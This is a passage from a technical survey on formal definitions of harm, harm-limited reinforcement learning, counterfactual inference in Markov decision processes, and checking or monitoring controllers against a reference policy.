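Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. In another example, an AI assistant manages a client's investment, which has an uncertain return. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make an additional trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the additional trade, because it prefers to resize or cancel the investment. An assistant with λ above about 12 chooses the trade, because it can never leave the client worse off than doing nothing.

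Richens and colleagues also prove that no objective based only on the circumstances, action and outcome can reliably avoid harm. Under mild conditions, some change in how outcomes arise will always make the best policy for that objective needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains. Much as with the two machines with one trace, the problem is that such an objective gives the same score whether or not the action changed the outcome. The theorem does not show how likely these changes are in practice.

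### Harm as a cause of a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start instead from Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause. They make it contrastive, so that a cause has the form "x rather than x′ caused outcome o rather than o′". They also replace the default action with a default utility d, the level of well-being that a person could reasonably expect. An action x harms someone if it meets two conditions:

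- **H1:** The actual outcome is worse than the default, so u(o) < d.
- **H2:** For some alternative x′ and some better outcome o′, x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

"Strict harm" adds a third condition, H3, that the outcome that would actually have followed from x′ is at least as good as o. That outcome can differ from o′ if the cause depends on a contingency.

H1 separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but he had no reason to expect the clubs. If Batman had bought him a set every year, the default would be higher and Robin could claim harm.

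In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers define the amount of harm as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

and take the largest value over all alternatives and outcomes that meet the causal condition. For example, a diner with a $100 bill leaves a $1 tip where 20% is customary. Let the utility of a tip be its size divided by 100, so that d is 0.2. If the diner had only $5, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because she could not have given the customary tip. If she had $30, it is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. Giving $20 would do no harm, although $30 would be better for the waiter.

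### When another controller would have done the same

The two approaches differ most clearly on preemption. Suppose a controller releases a poisonous gas, and a second controller would have released it if the first had not. Utility is 0 if the gas is released and 1 otherwise.

| | First controller | Second controller | Gas | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | releases | idle | yes | 0 |
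| First controller idle | idle | releases | yes | 0 |
| First controller idle, second held idle | idle | idle | no | 1 |

A plain comparison with inaction uses the first two rows and gives no harm, since people would have been poisoned anyway. The causal definition can use the third row, because the second controller was in fact idle. With a default utility of 1, the first controller did harm of 1. It also did strict harm, because the gas would have been no worse if the first controller had stayed idle.

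A rule that a controller must do no worse than inaction therefore has a serious loophole. If each of two controllers would release the gas if the other did not, either can release it without breaking the rule.

Richens and colleagues can close this loophole with a second measure, path-specific harm, which excludes the effect that passes through the second controller. That controller then stays idle in the comparison, and the harm is again 1. They regard total harm and direct harm as answers to different questions. In one of their examples, a thief steals $1 from a man and so prevents another thief from stealing $2. In another, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Both examples have the same causal model, with a total harm of 0 and a direct harm of 1. They think direct harm is the relevant measure for the theft and total harm for the shooting.

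Under the causal definition, an action can also count as harm when it prevents something worse. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. It steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, who would have suffered worse injuries in a collision. If we hold fixed that the collision did not happen, Bob would have been unhurt without the turn, so the turn harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have led to worse injuries. Bob might reply that the car should have alerted him and that he could have avoided both crashes. If he is right, the car did strictly harm him compared with that alternative.

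Similarly, opening the weak dam's gate harms the field's owner in this sense if the model has a separate variable for the burst, even though it saves the town. With the owner's own utility and "no flood" as the default, the harm is strict if the burst would have spared the field. To use the causal definition for a rule about inaction, an engineer would therefore have to combine the utilities of everyone affected and require H3, which *Quantifying Harm* leaves out for simplicity. Even then, the rule would be stricter than plain comparison, because it would still forbid releasing the gas.

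### Objections and replies

Beckers and colleagues score the treatments differently, taking being cured as the default and comparing each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients, and Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients and harms all of them, including those the disease would have killed.

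| Choice | Harm compared with no treatment | Harm under the causal definition |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0.46 |

The last causal figure follows from the same model, in which half of untreated patients die and at least one treatment would have saved 92% of them. Beckers and colleagues object that with "no treatment" as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so the doctor would prefer treating nobody to Treatment 2. That is true if the doctor's only aim is to minimise harm. Under the objective U − λh, no treatment scores 0.5, so Treatment 2 is better if λ is below 3. But Richens and colleagues use values of λ as high as 100 when choosing drug doses.

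Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures side effects against no treatment or a placebo. A drug that works less well than another is less beneficial, but people do not usually call it harmful.

Another objection concerns a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. If the guideline treatment is the default action, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, not a judgement that an action is right, and that the natural comparison here is with no treatment. The prescription then counts as harmful, but the analyst still has to choose the default. Beckers and colleagues object that the choice of causal paths is also left to the analyst, although their own default utility is a matter of judgement too.

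In the other direction, Richens and colleagues argue that too many things count as harm under the causal definition. For example, a soldier is drowning, his officer does not try to rescue him, and an enemy sharpshooter kills him. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. That second sharpshooter did not fire, so under the definition the analyst may hold that fact fixed. The officer's decision then counts as a cause of the death and as a harm, although no attempt could have succeeded. H3 does not rule this out, because the two outcomes are equally bad.

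This objection is strong because it uses the same step that gave the right answer about the gas. In both cases, the analyst holds a second agent idle even though it would have acted. The cases seem to differ in that the controller released the gas itself, whereas the officer did nothing, but the definition treats acts and omissions alike.

Richens and colleagues also give the case of a thief whose victim gets the money back from a sympathetic coworker. The victim ends up no worse off than he expected, so H1 fails, and the theft did no harm under the definition that requires H1. Under the path-specific definition, the amount stolen still counts as harm.

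They add that the causal definition is too hard to compute for most machine learning. Deciding whether an action did harm is as hard as checking whether a combination of events is a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, and computing the amount of harm is as hard as computing a degree of responsibility. Beckers and colleagues expect the models to be small in practice, and note that the simple but-for test is often enough and much faster. That may hold for a single accident, but is less likely to hold for a controller that acts thousands of times.

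Researchers in precision medicine have a related dispute over whether harm should count more than benefit. Mueller and Pearl suggest weighting the probability of harm more heavily than that of benefit, while Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive. With only Treatment 2 available, the two sides would disagree about whether to use it if harm had more than four times the weight of benefit.

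### Limiting harm in AI systems

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", in which a verifier would prove that an AI system meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. A limit on harm is a natural candidate for the specification, but the world model would then need to support counterfactuals about individual cases as well as predict outcomes.

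Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler measure that an agent can learn from data. The harm rate of action a in state x is the probability that its immediate outcome is worse than that of a reference action a′ for the same individual:

HR(x; a, a′) = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

Their method estimates this rate for each recorded decision, subtracts β times the rate from the recorded outcome, and trains a policy on the adjusted data with a standard algorithm. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the learned policy's harm approaches that of the best policy for the adjusted objective as the amount of data grows. The method controls average harm but does not guarantee that any particular person avoids harm.

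The data never contain both outcomes for one person, so the researchers cannot estimate the correlation ρ between the outcomes. They have to assume a value and recommend trying several.

Their main test used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four drug combinations. The reference action was one of these combinations rather than no treatment. The ranges in the table cover ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1.

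| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| Limits harm, β = 3 | 5.32 to 5.70 | 0.122 to 0.130 |
| Limits harm, β = 5 | 5.09 to 5.25 | 0.081 to 0.113 |
| Limits harm, β = 7 | 4.90 to 5.10 | 0.065 to 0.077 |
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 0.383 |
| Random | 3.36 | 0.339 |

Limiting harm reduced the harm rate by 51% to 76%, while the outcome fell by 6% to 19%. These are estimates from recorded decisions, since nobody treated patients with the new policies. The harm rates of the other three policies do not change with ρ, although the formula for the rate depends on it. The researchers may have evaluated these policies with a single value of ρ, which would make the comparison less reliable.

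The method can use a reference policy instead of a fixed action, but it still compares the two choices one step at a time, from the state the learned policy has reached. It therefore has the same weakness that stepwise inaction has when it doesn't compare futures. If a drug damaged a patient's health months later, the method would not count this as harm when the policy chose the drug, and later comparisons would start from a state that already included the damage.

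## Checking a controller against a reference policy, 2022 to 2026

Li and colleagues' method compares a learned policy with its reference one decision at a time. A verifier can compare whole runs, but someone first has to settle what "no worse than the reference policy" means for a run. There are at least three possibilities:

- **For every input sequence:** whenever the controller's run ends in harm, the reference policy would have led to harm on the same inputs.
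- **In probability:** harm is no likelier under the controller than under the reference policy.
- **Run by run:** the chance that the controller does harm where the reference policy would not is at most some small number δ.

Harm here means a yes-or-no event, such as a flood or a crash, which is a simpler definition than those based on utilities or actual causes. The reference policy may be to do nothing.

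### Giving both policies the same inputs

To check every input sequence, an engineer can run two copies of the system side by side. The controller acts in one copy, the reference policy acts in the other, and both copies receive the same inputs. Let h_c become true when the controller's copy first suffers harm and stay true from then on, and let h_r do the same for the reference copy. If the system is deterministic, each input sequence produces one pair of runs, and the requirement is an ordinary LTL formula about the pair:

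| If the controller's copy suffers harm, the reference copy must suffer harm | Formula |
|---|---|
| by the same time | G(h_c → h_r) |
| at most k steps later | G(h_c → Xᵏ h_r) |
| at some time | F h_c → F h_r |

Here Xᵏ stands for k copies of X.

Suppose the weak dam would burst only at the end of a rainy day, and harm means that the field or the town floods. The controller opens the gate at noon and floods the field. The reference copy is still dry at noon, so G(h_c → h_r) is false. F h_c → F h_r is true because the town in the reference copy floods in the evening. The formula with k is true if k steps are enough to get from noon to the evening flood.

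A finite pair of runs can refute the versions with a time limit. If the controller's copy has flooded and the reference copy has stayed dry until the limit, no later event can satisfy the formula. Without a limit, no finite pair of runs can refute the formula, because the reference copy might still flood. A model checker can decide this version on a finite-state model by looking for a loop in which h_c stays true and h_r stays false, but a program that only monitors the running system could never report a violation. This version is also very lenient, since a controller that floods a field today satisfies it if the field would have flooded in a hundred years under the reference policy.

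Running two copies of a system side by side is a form of self-composition. If the system has n states and both policies depend only on the current state, the pair has up to n² states. Gerlach and colleagues describe self-composition as computationally demanding, and note that it is needed to check requirements that compare paired runs at every step, even when the policies are fixed.

A more serious problem arises when the environment reacts to the controller. Suppose a self-driving car pulls out of a parking space, and an oncoming driver swerves to avoid it and hits a pedestrian. The reference policy is to stay parked. If the driver's steering is an input, the driver also swerves in the reference copy, where nothing is in the way, and hits the pedestrian there too. The controller passes the check because harm occurs in both copies.

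The remedy is to include the driver's reactions in the model, so that the only inputs are things the car cannot influence, such as whether the driver is paying attention. These inputs are often unobserved, and the engineer may know only how likely each value is.

### Comparing probabilities

In a model with probabilities, the requirement can be

Pr_controller(F harm) ≤ Pr_reference(F harm)

If both policies are fixed and have finite memory, each turns the Markov decision process into a Markov chain. Any probabilistic model checker can compute the two probabilities by solving linear equations, and the engineer compares them.

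In the earlier example of the weak dam, opening the gate reduces the probability that the town floods from 0.9 to 0.1 but is certain to flood the field. Opening it therefore passes the check for the town and fails the check for the field. An engineer who considers a flooded town 100 times as bad as a flooded field can instead compare 100 × Pr(town floods) + Pr(field floods), which is 11 with the gate open and 90 with it shut.

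The comparison is harder when the policies are not fixed. The controller may still be under development, or the model may leave some choices to an operator or to traffic. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, study requirements that compare weighted sums of probabilities under such open policies. With one start state, s, for the controlled system and another, t, for the reference system, the requirement is

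∀σ₁ ∀σ₂. Pr(F harm from s under σ₁) ≤ Pr(F harm from t under σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ range over all permitted policies, including those that use memory and toss coins. The method searches for a violation, which is a pair of policies for which the first probability minus the second is above 0:

1. It lists every combination of start state and policy in the formula, and treats each as a separate problem.
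2. It adds a memory to each state that records which target sets the run has already visited. It then gives a reward on the first visit to each target set, equal to that probability's weight in the formula. Here the reward is 1 for harm in the controlled system and −1 for harm in the reference system.
3. It computes the highest expected total reward for each combination, using linear programming or a faster approximation. The expected reward equals the weighted sum of probabilities.
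4. It adds up the results and compares the total with the threshold.

For the requirement above, this means comparing the highest possible probability of harm under the controller with the lowest possible probability under the reference policy. A controller can fail this check even if it is safer than the reference in all traffic. Suppose the controller's probability of harm ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 depending on the traffic, and the reference's is 0.1 higher in any given traffic, so it ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. The check fails because the controller's highest probability, 0.3, is more than the reference's lowest, 0.2.

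Using one policy variable for both systems does not hold the traffic fixed. Gerlach and colleagues prove that a policy with memory can behave differently depending on where the run started, so the traffic can still be at its worst for the controller and at its best for the reference. The engineer has to write the traffic's behaviour into the model to keep it the same for both.

### What open policies cost

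The method's running time is exponential only in the number of probabilities in the formula. The following results concern whether suitable policies exist:

| Question | Policies with memory and coin tosses | Policies without either |
|---|---|---|
| Can one policy make harm likelier than another does? | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Can two policies make harm equally likely? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
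| Can a weighted sum with any number of target sets reach a threshold? | PSPACE-hard, at most exponential time | NP-complete |

Comparing a controller with a reference policy uses the first row. The weighted sum for the field and the town also takes polynomial time, because it has only two target sets.

An exact probability of harm is easier to achieve when a policy can toss coins, because it can then mix two other policies. If one policy leads to harm with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.3, tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between them gives exactly 0.2. Without coin tosses, a program has to search for a policy that gives exactly the right number, which is as hard as finding a route through a network that visits every node once.

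One of the researchers' case studies uses John von Neumann's trick for getting a fair coin toss from biased bits. It draws two bits, returns the first if they differ, and otherwise tries again. This is exactly fair if every bit has the same bias. If each bit's probability of being 0 can be anything between 0.59 and 0.61, the tool shows that the probabilities of the two results can differ, but never by more than 0.05. An engineer could use the same kind of formula to require that a controller's choices make almost no difference to the risk of harm.

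In 2026, Gerlach and colleagues added events that recur infinitely often and combinations of several comparisons. An example of the first is a ring of processes that pass tokens to their neighbours until only one token is left. The standard requirement is that the ring reaches this state with probability 1, which it still does if one faulty process never passes its token on. Checking whether neighbouring processes are equally likely to hold a token infinitely often detects the fault. Combining comparisons is useful for design, since an engineer may want a single policy that is no more likely than the reference to flood the field and no more likely to flood the town.

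Logics for more general probabilistic hyperproperties can also express all this, but model checking for them is undecidable on Markov decision processes. The restricted class is easier because, once the policies are fixed, a program can compute each probability separately on the original model. Gerlach and colleagues built a prototype on the model checker Storm and compared it with HyperProb and HyperPAYNT, two tools for general logics. They report that the prototype was orders of magnitude faster on the tools' benchmarks that it can handle.

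However, the tools did not always solve the same problem. HyperProb and HyperPAYNT search only for policies without memory or randomness, which can change both the answer and the difficulty. They also use exponential-time algorithms even where a polynomial-time one exists. The prototype's speed comes partly from approximate arithmetic, which can be inconclusive when the two sides of the comparison are almost equal. Checking a controller that is exactly as safe as its reference would therefore require the slower exact mode.

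### How often the harms coincide

A controller can pass the comparison of probabilities and still harm many people who would have been safe under the reference policy, provided that it spares as many others. Suppose each policy does harm with probability 0.2. These probabilities are compatible with very different overlaps:

| | Both do harm | Only the controller does | Only the reference does | Neither does |
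|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm on the same occasions | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Independent | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Never on the same occasion | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The chance that the controller does harm where the reference would not can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.2. In general, if the controller does harm with probability a and the reference with probability b, this chance lies between max(0, a − b) and min(a, 1 − b). As with the two medical treatments, more data on either policy cannot narrow this range.

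To get a single number, one has to assume how the random factors behind the two runs are related. Researchers write each step of the decision process as an equation,

next state = f(state, action, noise)

and keep the noise the same while changing the action. This resembles running two copies on the same inputs, except that the inputs are now unobserved and have to be inferred from the run.

### Gumbel-max noise and the logic PCFTL

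In 2019, Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed a popular form for this equation, the Gumbel-max model. At each step, every possible next state s gets an independent random number g_s from the Gumbel distribution, which one can generate as −log(−log u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. The system moves to the state with the highest value of

log P(s | state, action) + g_s

This reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. To find out what another action would have done, a program draws noise values, discards those that would not have produced the observed step, and uses the rest to simulate the other action.

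Gumbel-max models satisfy counterfactual stability, which means that the observed outcome stays the same under another action unless that action multiplies the probability of some other outcome by a larger factor than the probability of the observed one. For example, if a car crashed under a controller with a crash probability of 0.2, it would also have crashed under a reference policy with a probability of 0.4.

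*Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) builds a temporal logic, PCFTL, on these models. Its main operator, I@t.P≥q(φ), means that φ would have had probability at least q if, t steps ago, someone had made the change I. The change is usually a switch to another policy. With t = 0, the operator describes a switch made now, and with no change, it is the ordinary probability operator. All the temporal operators have time limits.

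After an observed run, the run-by-run requirement can take this form, with "eventually" limited to the last t steps:

∅@t.P≥1(F harm) → reference@t.P≥0.95(F harm)

The symbol ∅ means "no change", so the left side is true exactly when harm occurred in those steps. In that case, the formula requires that the reference policy, under the same noise, would have had at least a 95% chance of doing harm too. Kazemi and Paoletti give a similar formula that they call a regret monitor, which checks whether another policy would have met a safety level that the current policy did not meet.

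The operator can also continue past the end of the observed run. If neither policy has hit an obstacle so far but one has left the robot in a more dangerous position, the two would look equally safe in a comparison limited to the past. PCFTL continues both runs with fresh noise, which captures some delayed effects that a one-step comparison misses.

The tool samples runs until it has enough evidence to decide whether a formula holds. In tests on four small grid worlds, Kazemi and Paoletti compared a policy trained for 10 million steps with one trained for 200 steps, and required a success probability of at least 0.9. The tool accepted the first policy and rejected the second in every case, after at most 125 samples. Because the policies were so different, these tests show little about how the tool handles closer comparisons. The settings allowed up to a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a policy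 that clearly misses the threshold, which is high for a safety check. A user can lower that chance by taking more samples.

### What the noise model assumes

When both actions can lead only to the same two states, "harm" and "no harm", the Gumbel-max model makes the harms coincide as often as their probabilities permit. If the controller's action does harm with probability a and the reference policy's with probability b, the chance that only the controller does harm is max(0, a − b). This is the lowest possible value, and so the most favourable result for the controller. If a and b are both 0.2, for example, then under this model the controller never does harm where the reference would not.

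The verdict changes if the engineer defines the states differently. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the observed action and the alternative have no possible next state in common, the observation has no effect in the Gumbel-max model, and the ordinary transition probabilities apply. Suppose the state also includes the car's lane, and the two policies choose different lanes. The two crashes are then different states, and the chance that only the controller crashes is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 instead of 0.

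This is a particular problem for long runs, because the alternative run drifts away from the observed one until the two share no next states. Kazemi and colleagues therefore remove actions that would take the alternative run out of the observation's influence, or require some influence at least once within a chosen number of steps. In tests on a grid world, an epidemic model and a model of sepsis treatment, they still found optimal or nearly optimal policies. Their approach suits a search for better actions, but it is less useful for checking a given reference policy, because the engineer cannot remove actions that the reference would have taken.

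### Bounds over every compatible causal model

In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) compute the range of answers over all causal models that fit the transition probabilities, instead of choosing one noise model. A causal model of one step gives a probability to every rule that assigns a next state to each pair of state and action. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 10²⁰ such rules, too many to optimise over directly. They prove that the solution always reduces to short formulas.

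The simplest formula covers actions with no next state in common. Picture the noise as a bar of length 1. The observed outcome takes up a stretch of length p, its probability under the action taken. The outcome of interest under the other action takes up a stretch of length q. Causal models can place the stretches differently, so they overlap by at least max(0, p + q − 1) and at most min(p, q). Dividing by p gives the probability of the other outcome, given what happened:

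max(0, p + q − 1)/p ≤ counterfactual probability ≤ min(p, q)/p

If the controller does harm with probability p = 0.2 and the reference is safe with probability q = 0.8, this range is 0 to 1. Multiplying it by 0.2, the chance of observing harm, again gives the overall range of 0 to 0.2.

When the actions share next states, Lally and colleagues narrow the range with two assumptions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the alternative run, and that failing to see a possible outcome cannot make it more likely. In one of their examples, the Gumbel-max model violates monotonicity by raising a state's probability from 0.6 to 0.65, although that state could have occurred in the observed step and did not. The state's probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1 without assumptions, but must be exactly 0.6 with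 both.

The formulas give these ranges for the chance that only the controller does harm, when its own probability of harm is 0.2:

| Reference policy | No assumptions | Both assumptions | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm 0.2, same next states | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm 0.1, same next states | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Harm 0.2, different next states | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.16 |

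Under the stability assumption, a small change in a probability can make the range jump. If the reference's probability of harm in the first row were 0.199 instead of 0.2, the upper end would rise from 0 to about 0.16. A verdict of 0 is therefore fragile when it depends on two probabilities being equal. Lally and colleagues also give versions of the formulas without these assumptions, for use when an expert doubts them.

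The method computes a probability range for every possible transition at each step of a run, producing a decision process with intervals in place of probabilities. A program can then find the lowest and highest expected reward of a given policy, or the policy with the best worst case. To bound the chance that the reference would have avoided an observed harm, an engineer can assign a reward of 1 for finishing without harm and evaluate the reference policy.

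The researchers mainly tested the search for better policies. They took 100 observed runs in each environment and compared their policies with those from the Gumbel-max model, using the worst case over all the compatible models:

| Environment | Average width of the ranges | Worst-case reward, from bounds | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max | Time, bounds | Time, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
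| Grid world, reliable moves | 0.08 | 346 | 304 | 0.26 s | 56 s |
| Grid world, unreliable moves | 0.55 | −81 | −230 | 0.34 s | 55 s |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 | 688 s | 2,940 s |
| Frozen lake | 0.31 | 37 | 3 | 0.40 s | 100 s |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | −99 | −221 | 7 s | 74 s |

The policies from the bounds score best in the table, as expected, because they maximise exactly the measure it reports. The size of the gap is more informative, because it shows how much a policy can lose if the Gumbel-max model is wrong. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes achieved a better average reward, for example after a catastrophic run in the sepsis model. The speed-up of between 4 and 251 times comes from using formulas instead of drawing noise samples.

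An average width of 0.55 also shows that when actions often fail, the transition probabilities only loosely constrain what would have happened in a particular run. The assumptions helped little there, reducing the width only from 0.65 to 0.55.

All these methods also assume that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at other steps. A hidden factor that persists across steps, such as a weak dam or a patient's allergy, breaks this assumption unless the state includes it.

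### When the probabilities are estimates

Engineers often estimate transition probabilities from data. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extend the formulas to this case. They compute a confidence interval for every transition probability, then find the widest counterfactual range that any probabilities within those intervals allow. If stability and monotonicity hold and the intervals contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the counterfactual ranges are valid with at least 90% confidence. They assume they know in advance which transitions are possible. Inferring this from data also works, but requires assuming a minimum probability for any possible transition.

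The upper ends of the ranges are exact, but some lower ends are not when actions share next states. These lower ends depend on a sum of upper bounds, and there may be no single set of probabilities that reaches all of those bounds at once. For these cases, the researchers give a quick, cautious formula and a slower optimisation that finds the exact value.

They tested the ranges by using only runs of a worse policy to estimate how well a good policy would do in the grid world with reliable moves. This is close to checking a reference policy from a controller's runs. The good policy's true value was 333.

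| Transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 |
| Estimated from 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 |
| Estimated from 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 |
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 |

Every range contains the true value. More data brings the bounds closer to 249 and 387 but cannot narrow the range any further than that, because the remaining gap comes from not knowing the causal model.

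In the same paper, Lally and colleagues look for the smallest number of changed actions that would have guaranteed a given expected reward in the worst case. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing one action was enough to avoid the fire in most of the alternative runs, and changing two let over 60% of them reach the goal. With the Gumbel-max model, the reported number of changes was often lower than necessary. Lally and colleagues describe their result as a robust counterpart of an actual cause because it is also a minimal set of changes, but it must work on average and under every compatible model.

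### Verifying harm itself

None of the tools described here verifies a full definition of harm. Counterfactual harm, as Richens and colleagues define it, averages max(0, U_reference − U_controller), so a benefit in one case cannot cancel a harm in another. PCFTL has an operator that compares two policies by pairing their outcomes under the same noise, but the operator averages the signed difference. The bounds of Lally and colleagues are also on expected reward. If a run earned 0 and the reference would have earned 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average difference is 0, but the expected harm is 0.5.

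For a single yes-or-no harm in an observed run, this problem does not arise, because the reference can only have avoided the harm or repeated it. For graded harms, a tool could add the reward so far to the state and apply the maximum at the end of the run, but this would make the model much larger. Requirements in temporal logic are another gap. Lally and colleagues leave complex temporal properties to future work, while PCFTL handles them when they have time limits but relies on the Gumbel-max model.

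All three versions of the requirement also have the loophole shown in the poisonous gas example, unless the engineer knows about the second controller and chooses a reference policy that keeps both controllers idle.

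## What a monitor can decide while the system runs, 2016 to 2026

Checking a controller against a reference policy in advance requires a model of the whole system. Engineers may not have one, because the supplier keeps the design secret or because nobody fully understands a machine-learned component. Runtime verification instead uses a monitor, a program that watches the system while it runs and reports when the system has definitely met or violated a requirement.

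### Which requirements a monitor can settle

A monitor has only ever seen a finite part of an execution. A requirement is monitorable if every finite observation has some continuation after which the verdict is final, whatever happens later. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, give three examples:

| Formula | What would settle it | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|
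| G a | one step without a (violated) | yes |
| F a | one step with a (satisfied) | yes |
| G F a | nothing finite | no |

No monitor can ever decide G F a ("a occurs infinitely often"), because after any finite number of steps a may still stop for good or keep recurring. Even a monitorable property may not get a verdict in every run. For example, a monitor for G a ("a holds at every step") never reaches a verdict if a always holds.

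The requirement F h_c → F h_r means that if harm ever occurs in the controller's run, it must also occur in the reference run, with no time limit. No finite observation can refute this requirement, but it is monitorable because harm in the reference run satisfies it permanently.

### Why one execution cannot establish a cause

Suppose a monitor has no information about the system and observes a single execution, in which the input a arrives and a failure f follows. At least two systems could have produced this execution. One produces these outputs whatever its inputs are, so f would have happened without a. The other also produces them if a arrives, but never fails if a is missing.

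Both systems produce the same observations at every step, so the monitor must give the same verdict on both. The verdict "a caused f" is wrong for the first system, and "a did not cause f" is wrong for the second. A monitor that is never wrong must therefore stay undecided, no matter how long it runs or how much computation it uses. This argument extends the earlier example of two machines with the same trace to any execution in which f follows a.

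*If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) describes a related limit on monitoring requirements about what a system could do. For example, a server able to receive a query must not also be able to close the connection at that point. Each run shows only one first event, so a monitor needs two runs to detect a violation, one that starts with a query and one that starts with the connection closing.

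Two runs are not always enough to show a violation. Another requirement is that after a query, a server that can answer it must not also be able to allocate more memory. If the server answers in one run and allocates memory in the other, the query may have led to a different state each time. Achilleos and colleagues therefore let the engineer declare which actions always lead to the same state. Likewise, a second run in which neither a nor f occurs shows that f depended on a only if the system is deterministic, both runs start in the same state, and the other inputs are the same.

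### Watching several executions

Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2018), in *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties*, give a real example of a fault that appears only when someone compares executions. A conference website showed authors a table of their submissions. While a paper's status was still "pending", its session column read "not yet assigned" if the chair had accepted it and was blank if the chair had rejected it. Each row came from a separate execution and looked harmless by itself, but an author who compared rows could work out the decisions.

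Agrawal and Bonakdarpour published the first algorithm for monitoring a class of HyperLTL formulas in 2016. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, distinguish three ways in which the traces can reach the monitor:

- **In parallel:** a fixed number of executions run side by side.
- **In sequence, with a bound:** executions come one after another, up to a known number.
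- **In sequence, without a bound:** there may always be another execution.

In the first two cases, deciding whether a HyperLTL formula is monitorable is PSPACE-complete, which is no harder than for LTL. The same holds without a bound if the formula's quantifiers are all "for all" or all "there is".

Formulas of the form "for all traces, there is a trace" are hard to monitor when the number of executions has no bound. If a trace has no partner yet, the monitor cannot report a violation, because a later execution may supply one. It cannot report success either, because a later execution may itself lack a partner. Stucki and colleagues prove exactly when neither verdict is possible for formulas ∀π ∃π′. G P, where P compares the two traces at a single step. Such a formula is unmonitorable if every combination of values has some possible partner but not every combination can be its own partner.

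The "for all, there is" form of the floodgate rule has the same problem. After any number of rainy days with the gate open, a later day may still have the same rain, a shut gate and a flooded town.

The version for deterministic systems, which uses "for all" twice, avoids this problem. Given a time limit, two recorded days with the same weather are enough to refute it. But the monitor can't refute it until such a pair occurs, and it has to store the earlier days.

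Finkbeiner and colleagues reduce what a monitor has to store. In one of their examples, every paper submission must be visible to the programme committee one step later. If the monitor has stored a trace with submissions at the second and third steps, it can discard a trace with a submission only at the second, because any committee member's trace that meets the requirement for the former also meets it for the latter. Their tool, RVHyper, detects such cases. In a test with 100,000 random traces, it could discard most of them under a strict requirement, but fewer under a looser one.

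### Letting static analysis supply the missing executions

Stucki and colleagues call a monitor "black-box" if it treats every continuation as possible, and "gray-box" if it uses some knowledge of what the system can do. A gray-box monitor can decide formulas that a black-box monitor cannot. For instance, a monitor that has the transition table of either of the two machines could compute what would have happened without *a*.

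Distributed data minimality is a privacy requirement that forbids a program from collecting inputs in more detail than it uses. For any two different values of an input, there must be some setting of the other inputs for which the results differ. This requirement has the form "for all, there exists", and a black-box monitor can't decide it if there are infinitely many possible inputs.

In one test, a Java program calculates a motorway toll from the number of passengers and the hours at which a car passes three stations. The car passes the first station at hour 20 in one recorded trip and at hour 2 in another. The monitor, minion, checks whether changing 20 to 2 could ever change the toll. It cannot, because both hours have the night rate, so minion reports a violation after the second trip. Comparing the two trips directly would not have shown this, because they also differ in every other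 input.

To answer such questions, minion first uses symbolic execution, which runs the program on symbols instead of numbers and records a formula for each path. It then passes the question to an SMT solver. Stucki and colleagues tried it on four Java methods, using sets of 100 traces:

| | Symbolic execution | Random inputs | Inputs already reduced to what the program needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll, three stations | 31 s | violation, 0.6 s | undecided, 30 to 51 s |
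| Toll, two stations | 9 s | violation, 0.4 s | undecided, 14 to 17 s |
| Credit application | 2 s | violation, 0.4 to 0.5 s | undecided, 15 to 19 s |

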